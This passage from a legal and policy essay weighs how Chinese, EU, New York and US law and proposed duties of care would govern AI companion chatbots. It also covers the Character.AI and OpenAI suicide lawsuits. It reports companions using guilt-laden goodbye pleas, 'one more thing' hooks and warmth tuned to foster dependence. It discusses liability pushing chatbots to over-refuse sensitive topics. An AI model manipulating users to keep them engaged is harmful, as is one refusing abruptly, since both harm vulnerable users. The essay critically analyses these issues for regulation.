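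Providers also don't know whether a rare mistake would break the law. The law defines an unsafe feature as one that produces a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction, and the penalty is up to $25,000 per violation. If an app sent 50 messages a day to each of 10,000 teenagers in New York, and one message in 100,000 contained a forbidden sentence, it would send five such sentences a day. If each counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would grow by $125,000 a day. The company could argue that such a rare error is a malfunction, not a "design feature", but no court has yet decided whether that is right.

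### China's Interim Measures

Five Chinese government agencies issued the Interim Measures for anthropomorphic AI interaction services in April 2026, with effect from 15 July. The Measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in China. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt unless they involve such interaction. Whether a general-purpose chatbot is covered therefore depends on what it does, whatever its maker calls it. Latham & Watkins considers the Measures unlikely to reach providers based abroad (*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

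Article 8 contains two bans that bear directly on manipulation, and both protect adults as well as children. The first concerns excessive catering to users, emotional dependence and damage to real relationships. Translations differ on how these elements are connected. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), an English summary on a Chinese government website, joins them with "or", so inducing dependence would be enough to violate the ban. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's full Japanese translation, describes a sequence in which a service panders to users, thereby makes them dependent, and harms their relationships. If that reading is correct, the authorities would have to show something close to what researchers have struggled to show, that a companion draws people away from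 their friends and families.

The second ban covers psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and harms their lawful rights and interests. Like the EU's Article 5, it requires a technique, a distorted decision and a harm, but the harm need not be significant. The ban would fit well if a user lost money after a companion pleaded for a gift, but less well if the user lost half an hour of sleep.

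Article 10 prohibits a provider from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. This comes close to the view that whether a design is manipulative depends on why the company chose it. In principle, the ban covers a companion even if each of its messages is harmless.

Article 19 is the most concrete rule and the closest to the farewell experiments. Providers must offer an easy way to leave, and when a user asks to exit by closing a window, speaking a command or typing a keyword, they must promptly stop the service and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. It isn't certain that "I think I'll log off now" counts as a typed request, but it seems likely to, since users would normally type something like it when they want to leave.

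Providers also may not offer a virtual partner or virtual family member to anyone under 18, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companions.

China's fines are much smaller than those in Europe and New York. Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities can fine a provider at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even if the violation has damaged someone's health. They can also suspend new registrations or shut the service down, which a large company would presumably fear much more than a fine.

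### One message, two users

The table applies the laws to the message "I exist solely for you, please don't leave", sent in reply to a goodbye. It treats New York's S9051B and the Digital Fairness Act as if they were already in force.

| Law | Sent to the 15-year-old | Sent to the 40-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Age counts as a vulnerability, but one message is unlikely to cause significant harm | Probably lawful, since loneliness is not a listed vulnerability and the harm is hard to show |
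| Current EU consumer law | Possibly unfair, if the provider targets teenagers | Probably lawful, since an average consumer would not believe it |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Probably banned as manipulative | Probably banned as manipulative |
| "Reasonable measures" states | Unlawful if the provider did too little to prevent it | Usually outside the rules on manipulation |
| Connecticut | The provider probably should not have offered the companion at all | Outside the rule |
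| New York, S9051B | Banned, unless an approved age check mistook the user for an adult | Banned until the provider has checked his age, then allowed |
| China | Banned as obstructing exit, and the companion may not play a partner or relative | Banned as obstructing exit |

The 40-year-old has little protection in the United States, where the rules on manipulation mostly depend on the user's age. Yet a year of late-night conversations may have made him more susceptible to the plea than many teenagers would be. Legislators had reasons to rely on age, since adults are freer to decide what they read and the White House order made an exception for child safety. As a result, these laws hardly address the vulnerability that a companion itself creates.

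If the companion sent the same sentence in the middle of a conversation, China's rule on exits would no longer apply, and the authorities would have to rely on the vaguer bans in Article 8. In New York, sending it to the teenager would still be unlawful, because emotional appeals are banned there at any point in a conversation.

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits systems, so a regulator would not judge the message by itself. The case would be much stronger than the table suggests if there were evidence that the companion sent pleading messages every night for a year, and that users like this man lost sleep or withdrew from their friends.

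### Lists and standards

New York's list does not clearly cover the "one more thing" hook, which kept people chatting longest in the farewell experiments. The hook contains no flattery and no claim to a relationship, and it is hardly an emotional appeal. A provider could delete every sentence that sounds needy, keep the hook and have a good argument that it had complied. Yet the law may prohibit a chatbot from telling a child that it is proud of them for speaking up. The attorney general can add features to the list, but only after someone has noticed the tactic and written a regulation.

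Lists are supposed to make up for such gaps by being clear, and some items on New York's list are. For example, a company can check whether its chatbot uses information from last week. "Flattery" is less clear, because the statute doesn't define it and people disagree about where encouragement becomes flattery. A California State Assembly bill analysis tries to define "sycophantic" by a chatbot's primary purpose in validating what a user prefers or wants. That definition would allow honest encouragement, but applying it would require judging motive, which a list was meant to avoid.

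A standard such as "reasonable measures" or "likely to manipulate" would cover the hook even if nobody had predicted it, and would still allow the peanut warning. However, a provider learns what the standard requires only when a regulator or court applies it. Large companies can pay lawyers to guess. A cautious small company may drop harmless features or exclude teenagers altogether, while a careless one may assume that nobody will enforce a vague rule. Before the Commission published its proposal, the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* argued that broad principles strain enforcement and that the EU should prefer outright prohibitions. Among other measures, it suggested banning AI companions funded by advertising that rewards addiction. Such a ban would be easy to apply and would address the incentive directly, but it would not affect subscription apps.

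Many drafters now combine the two methods. The Digital Fairness Act would have a general ban, a blacklist and a power to extend the blacklist. Colorado's attorney general proposed detailed rules in August 2026 to accompany the state's law. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), a Chinese law article, criticises the definitions in the Interim Measures and recommends a general definition with listed examples. It also recommends considering users' mental state when deciding who is vulnerable. The combination works only if officials keep the list current, and in the EU it may cause a legal dispute, because the treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature.

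China's rule on exits avoids much of this difficulty because it depends on what the user has asked for, so nobody has to decide whether a reply was warm, flattering or sincere. If the user asks to leave and the companion keeps the conversation going, the provider has broken the rule, whether the companion wrote "I need you" or "one more thing". An inspector could test an app in an afternoon by saying goodbye to it 200 times, as De Freitas and colleagues did. The rule might occasionally prohibit a harmless question such as "Shall I save your story first?", but that seems a minor drawback.

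The same technique could extend to other clear requests, such as turning off notifications or cancelling a subscription. It can't cover a companion whose warmth a company has tuned for retention, because the user hasn't made a request that the company is refusing. China's Article 10 might apply if the company's goal was dependence, but the company would reply that it was aiming for satisfied customers. New York's engagement clause applies only when the pursuit of engagement overrides a safety guardrail, so it has less effect on a company with few guardrails. For adults, the proposed Digital Fairness Act comes closest to covering this kind of tuning, but a regulator would still have to persuade a court that making a companion more likeable had become manipulation.

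## What would a general duty of care require of a provider?

A general duty of care would require a provider to take "reasonable steps" to prevent harm, rather than ban specific wording. In principle, it could therefore cover both the "one more thing" hook and a companion whose warmth a company has tuned to keep subscribers. But "reasonable steps" could require very little of a provider or a great deal. Supporters of a duty also disagree about whom it should protect, which harms it should cover and whether a company should have to put users' interests ahead of its own.

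### Why a provider might owe one

Fraser and colleagues sort existing rules into three groups. "Locks and blocks" keep some people out, mainly children, or stop certain outputs, such as encouragement of self-harm. Relational measures address the user's relationship with the companion, for example by moving a distressed user to a less emotive model. Accountability measures make a company answerable through complaint procedures, reports to a regulator or lawsuits.

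None of the regimes they compare does all three well. Australia's code, which industry drafted and the country's eSafety Commissioner enforces with penalties of up to A$49.9 million, has strong locks, blocks and accountability but few relational measures. OpenAI's own policies go furthest on relationships, but nobody outside the company can enforce them. Fraser and colleagues would combine the best of each. (One of them, Ciriello, has an honorary advisory role with the eSafety Commissioner, which the paper discloses.)

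Fraser and colleagues think that even together these rules would fall short, because each addresses a particular risk and the underlying problem is power. Providers profit from users' reliance, while users, families and public services deal with the resulting distress and dependence. Many branches of law already impose heavier obligations on powerful parties that benefit from other people's reliance. Fraser and colleagues therefore propose adding an open-ended duty that a provider could not fulfil just by complying with the specific rules.

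This argument explains why the law should be wary of providers better than it explains what providers must do. A company could take every reasonable precaution against harm and still have as much power over its users as before. Fraser and colleagues leave a full theory of the duty to later work.

Hong Wu, of Oxford's law faculty, argues that AI companions give rise to a "relational" duty of care when a user is in serious need, though not to the duty a doctor owes (article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Wu on the Duty of Care for Companion AI*, 2026). Wu draws on care ethics, a branch of moral philosophy concerned with how people should respond to those who depend on them, and on a theory in which someone can come to owe care without having agreed to it. On that view, a company presumably couldn't escape the duty by describing its product as entertainment. The app's operator would bear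 most of the duty, and other companies in the supply chain would bear some.

Wu also identifies three ways EU law fits AI companions badly. It protects individual rights, but the harm arises within a relationship. It treats vulnerability as fixed, although vulnerability can emerge with use, as it did for the 40-year-old who began by practising Spanish. It also checks products, while care has to be continuous. But a provider has to notice serious need before it can respond, which means examining private conversations for signs of distress.

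*Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a discussion paper from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, argues that a provider's duties should depend on how people use its system, regardless of how it is marketed. A provider whose product people use in emotionally sensitive ways, including a general-purpose chatbot, would have to involve clinicians in its design, monitor outcomes and direct users to professional care when appropriate. It also could not use guilt to keep people from leaving, or let a companion present itself as in love with the user.

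A provider could avoid these obligations only by actively discouraging health-related use. The easiest way to do that is to turn away anyone who mentions depression, which worries me more for a chatbot that people already confide in than for a coding assistant.

The American proposals focus on children. In *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, Nonnecke (2026) argues that lawsuits come only after a child has been hurt, and that parents cannot anticipate every way a chatbot might cause harm. Nonnecke is senior director of policy at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose own paper, *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), would place the duty on companies that develop or deploy chatbots. These companies would have to show that they had taken care by testing for risks to minors and publishing the results.

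Nonnecke compares chatbots to cars and toys, which Congress made safer without ruining either industry. The comparison is a fair reply to warnings that regulation would harm innovation. But American car and toy law works largely through detailed standards and recalls, so the comparison supports specific rules at least as well as an open-ended duty.

### Care or loyalty?

Fraser and colleagues want providers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to "act in users' best interests". The second requirement goes well beyond ordinary care and is close to a duty of loyalty.

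The idea of applying such a duty to technology companies comes from privacy law. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the Yale law professor Jack Balkin argued that companies holding personal data resemble doctors and lawyers because people confide in them, depend on them and cannot easily check what they do. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog extended the idea to design, proposing to forbid companies from building tools or using data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Frei and Sparzynski have since proposed a similar duty for companion providers. According to Fraser and colleagues, the two argue that users are so exposed in these relationships that they can legitimately expect the company to act in their interests.

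Some state legislators have proposed versions of this duty. *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026), a Brookings Institution policy brief, cites a Virginia bill that would stop platforms from putting engagement ahead of users' well-being. A North Carolina bill would prohibit them from fostering emotional dependence but does not name any specific features.

Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). A company's directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders. If the business makes money by holding users' attention, the directors cannot serve both shareholders and users faithfully, and a promise of loyalty to users may only make the business look more trustworthy than it is. Khan and Pozen preferred changing the companies' business models and reducing their market power.

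Balkin replied that directors must always pursue profit within the law, so a statute could require them to put users first. That seems legally right, since shareholders can't insist that a company dump waste illegally. In practice, though, a companion provider depends on renewals, and a strict duty of loyalty might require it to tell some of its most devoted subscribers that they would be better off cancelling. Lawyers do tell clients not to sue, but professional bodies can disbar them, and they don't usually lose recurring income by giving that advice.

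A legislature could limit the duty of loyalty to moments when the provider's interests plainly conflict with the user's, such as when the user tries to leave, cancel or stop spending. The provider could operate as an ordinary business the rest of the time, but the duty would again not cover how it tunes the companion's warmth.

### Whom to protect, and from what

A duty of care that covers only minors is easier to pass into law, because few people object to protecting children and adults have more freedom to take risks. But the provider then has to know which users are minors. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) quotes Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. He expects this kind of liability to push companies towards checking identity documents or scanning faces, even where a bill doesn't require either.

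A duty towards everyone would apply without an age check, although a careful provider might still want to know a user's age to decide how much care to take. The duty would also cover adults, which creates a risk that a court or regulator would start judging how they should spend their free time. Ordinary negligence law offers some protection against this, because reasonable care doesn't require a company to prevent every risk that an informed adult chooses to run. For example, a pool operator can let adults use the diving board.

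What a duty of care requires depends just as much on which harms it covers. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), a Senate bill that would impose a duty of care on online platforms, covers harms including depression, anxiety, eating disorders, substance use, bullying and "compulsive usage", according to EFF. The rival House bill lists threats of violence, sexual exploitation and the sale of drugs and alcohol, among other things. These are easier to recognise than depression, which has many causes, but none of them describes a companion that makes a teenager dependent on it.

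Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, published in March 2026, would apply a duty of care directly to chatbots and cover "reasonably foreseeable" harms in general. The evidence so far better supports a duty covering suicidal crises and dependence than one covering loneliness.

### A worked case: the guilty goodbye

Suppose a service has a million users, and each receives one plea a week such as "I exist solely for you". Under Learned Hand's formula, the provider should remove these pleas if the burden of doing so is smaller than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss. De Freitas and colleagues found that this plea prolonged conversations by 26 seconds. All the other numbers used here are illustrative.

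Retraining the model and testing its goodbyes would cost $150,000 a year. The company also expects to lose $400,000 a year in renewals, which would bring the burden to $550,000.

On the other side are three kinds of loss:

- The pleas contribute to one death a year for every 100 million users. A service with a million users would expect 0.01 deaths a year, and at $10 million each the expected loss is $100,000.
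- One user in 10,000 becomes dependent enough to need treatment costing $4,000. That is 100 people and $400,000.
- Each user loses 26 seconds a week, which comes to about 376,000 hours a year across the service. At $10 an hour, this is worth about $3.76 million.

| Losses that count | Expected loss a year | If the burden is $150,000 | If the burden is $550,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | $100,000 | May keep the pleas | May keep the pleas |
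| Deaths and dependence | $500,000 | Must remove them | May keep the pleas |
| Deaths, dependence and lost time | $4.26 million | Must remove them | Must remove them |

A negligence court would be most likely to ignore the largest loss, because half a minute of unwanted chat is not an injury. A statute could require a regulator to count that loss, so the list of harms in the statute can decide the case.

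Whether the lost renewals count as part of the burden is also debatable. A pool operator that locked the exit to sell more drinks could hardly count the lost drink sales as a cost of unlocking it. Money that people pay because guilt kept them from leaving is mostly a transfer from them to the company. But some subscribers may like a clingy companion, and the change would be a real loss for them. The company could reduce that loss by turning the pleas off by default and keeping them for people who ask for such a character.

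Dropping this plea might not reduce renewals at all, since it put people off the app in the farewell experiments. A company would be more reluctant to drop the "one more thing" hook, which didn't put people off.

The probabilities are the least reliable numbers in the formula, because nobody has measured how often a plea leads to dependence or contributes to a death. The provider is best placed to measure this, but a duty that excused ignorance would reward companies for not looking. This is a good reason to require testing, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes, instead of leaving a court to apply the formula after an injury. A company under a duty of loyalty wouldn't need these estimates. It would ask whether the plea served the user, and a plea doesn't serve someone who wants to go to bed.

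### Safe harbours and the British precedent

Companies facing an open-ended duty usually ask for a safe harbour, a list of steps that protects them from liability if they follow it. Britain's online safety law moved in this direction. The government proposed a broad statutory duty of care for online platforms in 2019, but the Online Safety Act that Parliament passed in 2023 has separate duties on matters such as illegal content and children's safety. The regulator, Ofcom, issues codes of practice, and a platform that takes the measures in a code counts as having complied with the corresponding duty.

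SIIA, a software industry association, still describes the act as including a duty of care. Fraser and colleagues consider it risk regulation despite the name, and attribute the change to pressure to specify what companies had to do. They would let regulators and industry write guidance together, but following it would not settle whether a provider had met its duty.

Under the British approach, Ofcom can revise a code more easily than Parliament can amend an act, and a small company can find out what to do without hiring a lawyer. But a platform that follows the code has little legal reason to address a danger the code omits, and New York's list has the same weakness.

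A compromise is to treat compliance as evidence of care, but not as conclusive evidence. American negligence law treats industry practice the same way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though most tugs didn't carry them. By that reasoning, a companion provider couldn't defend making users feel guilty for leaving by showing that its competitors do the same.

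### Who would enforce it

Injured users could sue, as California's 2025 companion law allows, or a regulator could enforce the duty, or both. Lawsuits expose internal documents and don't depend on a regulator's budget or politics. But Fraser and colleagues point out that suing takes money and time and causes stress, which keeps many people from doing it. Compensation also depends on the defendant's ability to pay. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and that Disney made an opening bid of $20 million for a licence to its technology. Another company could therefore keep running the characters while families wait with other creditors to be paid.

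A regulator can act before anyone has been hurt, but only if it can find out what happens in private conversations. The Australian code helps by requiring annual compliance reports and staff responsible for safety. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission would probably be the federal enforcer. American Action Forum's *Kids Online Safety Act Could Do More Harm Than Good* says an earlier version of KOSA would have let the commission seek significant fines and imposed a duty to act in minors' "best interest", which resembles a duty of loyalty. The sponsors have since replaced this with an ordinary duty of "reasonable care".

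### The fight in Congress

Of the four federal proposals that have shaped the debate in 2026, only Blackburn's draft clearly applies a general duty of care to chatbots. It would also ban minors from using AI companions.

On 23 June, Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the SAFE KIDS Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026), providers would have to assess risks before offering a chatbot to children and pay for an independent safety audit every year. The bill would also ban chatbots from imitating human emotions in order to isolate children or make them unhealthily dependent. That ban would address chatbots that make users feel guilty for saying goodbye more directly than a general duty of care would, but only for children.

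The House passed its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June. It would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" on certain harms and would add parental controls for chatbots. Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, notes that this was the full House's first vote on children's online safety, and that the package leaves out KOSA's duty of care. The difference could matter a good deal, because a company can have a sensible policy against fostering dependence and still sell a companion that fosters it, whereas a duty of care would require reasonable care over the product itself.

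Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the committee responsible, defended the bill as "a floor, not the ceiling", because states could still pass stricter laws, including duties of care. Senator Richard Blumenthal, KOSA's Democratic co-sponsor, had already called the revised House text "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

On 5 August, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved four bills, including KOSA, which contains a duty of care. The full Senate had passed a similar version of KOSA by 91 votes to 3 in 2024. But Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, describes the dispute over the duty as one about social media, while the measures for AI companies concern privacy and "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use. Even if the House accepts the Senate's position, many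 companion services could still have no duty of care.

The two chambers planned to negotiate in the autumn, but Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported on 9 October that they had not reached a consensus. On 30 November, Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

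### The case against a duty

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has made the fullest case against a duty of care for chatbots. Its report *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) still accepts that child suicides and other recent events show a clear need for effective rules.

ITIF's *AI and Kids’ Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems* (2026) first objects that the duty is vague. It argues that existing case law doesn't define the duty, so companies would have to spend time and money on compliance and legal defence that they could otherwise have spent on safety features. Companies with few resources might close, and others might start charging for services that are now free. ITIF makes this argument about two duties of care combined with the repeal of Section 230, the law that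 limits platforms' liability for what users post, so a chatbot duty alone would presumably have a smaller effect.

Nonnecke replies that reasonableness adjusts to circumstances, so a court would be unlikely to hold a start-up to the same standard as a large company. This is only partly right, because courts generally don't lower the standard of care for a defendant that is short of money. Having fewer users would help a small provider more, because it lowers the provider's expected losses, but the provider would still need to handle a suicidal user competently.

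The second objection is that fear of liability will lead companies to block too much. If a provider might be liable for what its chatbot tells a teenager about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality, it may prevent the chatbot from discussing these subjects at all, perhaps with adults too. Truth on the Market's *The Law & Economics of Children's Online Safety* (2023) makes a related economic argument about platforms. It says that liability makes sense when it falls on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, but warns of "collateral censorship", in which a platform protects itself by removing more of its users' speech than necessary.

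The case for liability is stronger for a companion provider than for a social network, because the provider's own system writes the messages and the provider can change that system. But a duty of care could still lead providers to block too much, since a company is more likely to be sued over a conversation that went badly than over one its chatbot refused to have. A refusal could leave a suicidal teenager with nobody to talk to, so a well-drafted duty would also treat an abrupt refusal as a possible breach. Limiting the duty to design features such as pleas, hooks and memory would also help, but a companion's design is hard to separate from its words. Free-speech groups also think a duty may be unconstitutional, which is a question for the courts.

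ITIF also argues that families differ and that parents should decide what suits their children. Ambrose favours good parental controls, research, digital literacy and a setting on a child's device that identifies the user to apps as under age. The report praises one aspect of the CHATBOT Act, a bill from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz that would let parents set time limits and turn off rewards and notifications. It advises against banning chatbots for all minors, since some use them to practise social skills or get help with schoolwork. It also warns legislators against unfairly blaming flattery or assuming that chatbots are addictive.

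Parental controls are worth having, but they don't protect adults, and they work for minors only if a parent knows about the app. Americans for Responsible Innovation points to the popularity of romantic role-play chatbots among teenagers and suggests that teenagers may move to products with weaker safeguards without telling anyone. Bernstein adds that minors routinely get around such controls. A parent also can't see that training has led a companion to plead with users, or retrain it to stop.

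Some critics would prefer the industry to set its own standards. The R Street Institute's *KOSA’s Re-Animated Threat to Free Speech and Innovation* suggests an independent, industry-led body like the one that rates video games. Such a body's standards would be clearer than a general duty, but a company that profits from clingy companions could decline to join.

### Bans as recalls

Bernstein instead treats companions as a public health problem. A drug company has to show that a drug is safe before selling it, while a software company can usually release a product and learn its effects afterward. American regulators treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends a medical use. Bernstein would base that decision on the software's actual effects on health.

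A new companion would need approval before release. Its provider would have to show that the companion has adequate guardrails, doesn't encourage excessive use and doesn't displace human relationships. A regulator could order a recall of products already on the market. A provider could then disable a harmful feature through a software update, the way carmakers now fix some defects. Most recalls of cars and medical devices are voluntary, but Bernstein argues that companies cooperate because the regulator could compel them. Providers would also have to report how people use their companions and what harm results.

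Bernstein argues that the proposed bans on AI companions for minors amount to recalls, which remove an unsafe product until its maker has redesigned it. The US drug regulator first responds to over a third of applications with a letter listing deficiencies, and most companies that resubmit eventually get approval.

The comparison with a car recall works well for a companion that encourages self-harm or pleads with users who want to leave, because a company can repair those faults and still sell a companion. It works less well for bans on simulating a relationship at all, because a companion without that simulation is a different product. For a 15-year-old who wants a companion, such a ban would amount to a permanent recall rather than a repair like replacing a car's brakes.

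Bernstein answers two practical objections. Foreign companies could ignore American rules, but Apple and Google could remove those companies' apps from American stores. Some minors would evade age limits, but providers would at least have to exclude minors by default. Both answers are reasonable for mainstream products but weaker for a website that a teenager can open in a browser.

Bernstein's model differs from a duty of care mainly in who has the burden of proof. An injured user suing for negligence has to show that the companion caused harm, whereas Bernstein's model requires the provider to show that it doesn't. While the evidence is this incomplete, whichever side has the burden will often lose. Trials so far have lasted four weeks at most, so no company could yet show that its product leaves friendships intact over several years. A small company also could not afford a trial as large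 as the French one.

A regulator could require a provider to show before release only that its companion responds competently to suicidal messages and lets people leave when they say goodbye. A company can test both in days. Harms that develop more slowly, such as dependence, would then have to come under a continuing duty to monitor users and fix any problems found.

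## Can courts and regulators impose such a duty under existing law?

A court can hold that a companion provider owes its users a duty of care without a new statute, because negligence law already covers people who create foreseeable risks. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida accepted this argument at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI. The parties settled before a jury decided whether the company had been careless and whether that had caused a death.

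### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's maker, its two founders and Google in 2024, after the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The facts in the *Order* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) come from Garcia's complaint, because a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true.

Sewell started using the app in April 2023, aged 14, and talked mostly with characters based on *Game of Thrones*. One asked him to stay faithful and ignore other women's interest in him. He wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a day without the character, and he quit his school basketball team. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. In February 2024, he killed himself moments after the character asked him to "come home" in his last conversation.

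The defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell and therefore owed him no duty. Florida law does not usually require anyone to prevent another person's suicide unless they have taken custody of that person, as a hospital does. Judge Anne Conway found no authority for Garcia's argument that controlling the app amounted to custody. She instead found a duty because Florida requires anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, to take precautions. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew of the dangers when they released the app. This reasoning doesn't depend on how intimate the relationship was, so it could also apply to a general-purpose chatbot.

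Character.AI also argued that product liability did not apply because its app was a service. Judge Conway held that the app was a product where Garcia challenged its design, but not where she challenged the ideas its characters expressed. Garcia's design complaints included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to exclude indecent content, and characters with human habits such as stuttering. The distinction may be hard to maintain, because the judge also reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects, and a plaintiff could say that about almost anything a chatbot writes.

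Most of Garcia's other claims survived, including failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. Only her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress failed, although it seems the natural claim against an emotionally manipulative companion. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact, which is impossible for a chatbot, and the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell rather than his mother.

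The judge also let the claims against Google proceed. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI and had supplied computing services adapted to its needs while knowing of the dangers. The companies had signed a $2.7 billion licensing deal in 2024. Google could afford a judgment that Character.AI might not be able to pay.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several families' lawsuits. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and that the filings contained no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) lists cases in Colorado, New York and Texas alongside Garcia's. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that the court dismissed Garcia's case in October. Other judges may cite the 2025 order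 but don't have to follow it, and no appeals court reviewed it.

### Raine and the later cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. According to their complaint, OpenAI's own monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone. If that is true, OpenAI had a warning about Adam himself, which is much stronger evidence of foreseeability than knowing only that some users are suicidal. OpenAI replied that Adam had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, had broken its terms of use, and had received more than 100 suggestions to seek help.

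Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three more cases in October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died after what the complaint describes as three months of philosophical conversations. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said ChatGPT led Mathias to believe he was bound to suffer because of his good character. The words "eudaimonia", the Greek idea of a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions, though the count does not show who steered the conversation there. The other two plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, survived what they describe as psychosis induced by the chatbot.

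The San Francisco court is handling many of these lawsuits together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, which lets one judge decide their common questions. Each plaintiff still has to prove their own injury. In December 2026, KQED described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

OpenAI disputes foreseeability most strongly when the victim was not the user. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

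### From manipulation to a defect

American law has no general claim for being manipulated, so a plaintiff has to sue on a ground that courts recognise, such as a defective product or a missing warning.

Suppose a companion answers every goodbye with "I exist solely for you", and a user who feels unable to leave loses so much sleep that he needs treatment. His lawyers would look for the design decision behind the message, and might find that the company had trained the companion to prefer replies that users answer. They would then propose a safer alternative, such as leaving goodbyes out of the training score, and show that it was affordable. The audit by De Freitas and colleagues would help them, because one of the six apps it examined never used these tactics. They would also have to show that the safer design would have prevented his illness.

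Much of the philosophical dispute about manipulation is irrelevant in such a case. The user has to prove that he was injured, but not that the influence was hidden or that the company meant to mislead him.

The legal scholar Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero argues for treating dependence itself as a product defect. This theory would suit a case against a company that tuned its companion's warmth to retain users, since the plaintiff wouldn't need to find an objectionable message. A court would still have to distinguish a defective product from an attractive one that some people overuse. It could compare designs, as Kirk and colleagues did with warm and cold versions of one model. A jury could then weigh the extra dependency against the comfort that warmth gives, although a company would reply that few people want a cold companion.

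John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University quoted in JURIST, objects to strict liability, under which a company pays for harm however careful it was. He argues that courts see the harm in front of them but not the wider benefits of AI, so strict liability could discourage systems that do more good than harm. This concern is reasonable for companions, but it has less force against a design-defect claim that requires a safer alternative, because the company could adopt that alternative and stay in business.

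A failure-to-warn claim looks easier because adding a warning costs little. Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers, and Judge Conway let the claim proceed without requiring evidence that Garcia usually heeded warnings. But in Florida the claim fails if the plaintiff already knew about the risk or didn't read a warning that was provided. A company could therefore display a notice that companions can be habit-forming and gain a good defence against claims by adults who kept using them, even though the notice might do little for someone who was already dependent.

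### Why causation is the hardest part

American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, though there are exceptions.

Evidence that a user was fragile helps to show that harm was foreseeable but makes causation harder to prove. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who says he told ChatGPT about his delusions and that it deepened them. If he did tell it, OpenAI can hardly call the danger unforeseeable, but it can argue that the illness would have taken the same course anyway. Mathias Habib's lawyers, by contrast, stress that he was healthy and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. This removes some rival explanations but makes it easier for OpenAI to argue that nothing about him signalled danger.

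The plaintiff must also connect the harm to the particular defect, not just to the product. Until August 2024, Character.AI had an app-store rating for ages 12 and up, so an age check that enforced only that limit would have let Sewell in. Garcia would have had to show that a check would have given him a safer version or alerted his parents. A defence lawyer could also ask a jury to attribute Sewell's problems to social media, as his therapist did.

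Chat logs help fill some of these gaps because they record what the companion wrote and when the user's mood changed, but they can't show what would have happened if the companion had answered differently. The randomised trials don't settle this either, since they mostly measure averages.

### What juries have decided about social media

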